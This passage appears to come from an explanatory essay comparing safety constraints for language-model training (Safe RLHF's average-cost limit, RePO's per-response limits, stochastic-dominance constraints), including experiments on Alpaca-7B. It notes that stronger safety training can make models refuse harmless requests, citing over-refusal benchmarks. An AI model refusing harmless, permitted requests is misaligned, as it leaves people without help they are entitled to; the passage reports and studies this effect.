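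Another of their experiments isolates the offsetting better. They chose training prompts on which Alpaca-7B already had an average cost below zero, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training with Safe RLHF didn't make it safer, and about a third of the responses in each batch were still unsafe at the end. With RePO, only a few responses in each batch of 128 were unsafe. This is what one would expect if the limit on average cost stops making training favor safer responses once the model meets it.

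A limit on every response also depends more on the cost model's accuracy, because scoring errors can partly cancel out in an average but not when each response is judged separately. One cost model that Peng and colleagues trained on the same dataset correctly classified responses as safe or unsafe 86% of the time.

The experiments don't measure the other half of safety compensation, in which some responses become too cautious. The PKU-SafeRLHF prompts and the additional datasets mostly concern harmful or controversial subjects, so the results don't show how often each model refuses a harmless request. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) notes that stronger safety training can cause such refusals. Benchmarks such as XSTest and OR-Bench measure them with harmless questions that contain alarming words. Testing RePO and Safe RLHF on these benchmarks would show whether RePO's extra safety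 comes with more refusals of harmless requests.

History-wise limits could in principle reduce a language model's helpfulness only slightly when dangerous histories are rare, because the model can nearly always refuse. If it refuses only the prompts that would lead to unsafe responses, the loss is at most the share of such prompts multiplied by the helpfulness the model gives up by refusing them.

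### Limits on the whole distribution of harm

Other recent methods replace the limit on average cost but still don't limit the cost on each prompt. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) argue that an expected cost can miss rare catastrophic responses. Their constraint uses *first-order stochastic dominance*, which requires that the model's cost be no more likely to exceed any threshold than a cost drawn from a comparison distribution.

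This prevents a model from offsetting a few extremely harmful responses with many very safe ones, unless the comparison distribution has equally harmful responses. But it doesn't account for which prompts lead to the harm. If one model gives dangerous advice on 1% of prompts, all about medication, and another gives advice with the same cost on a different 1%, all about weapons, their cost distributions can be identical.
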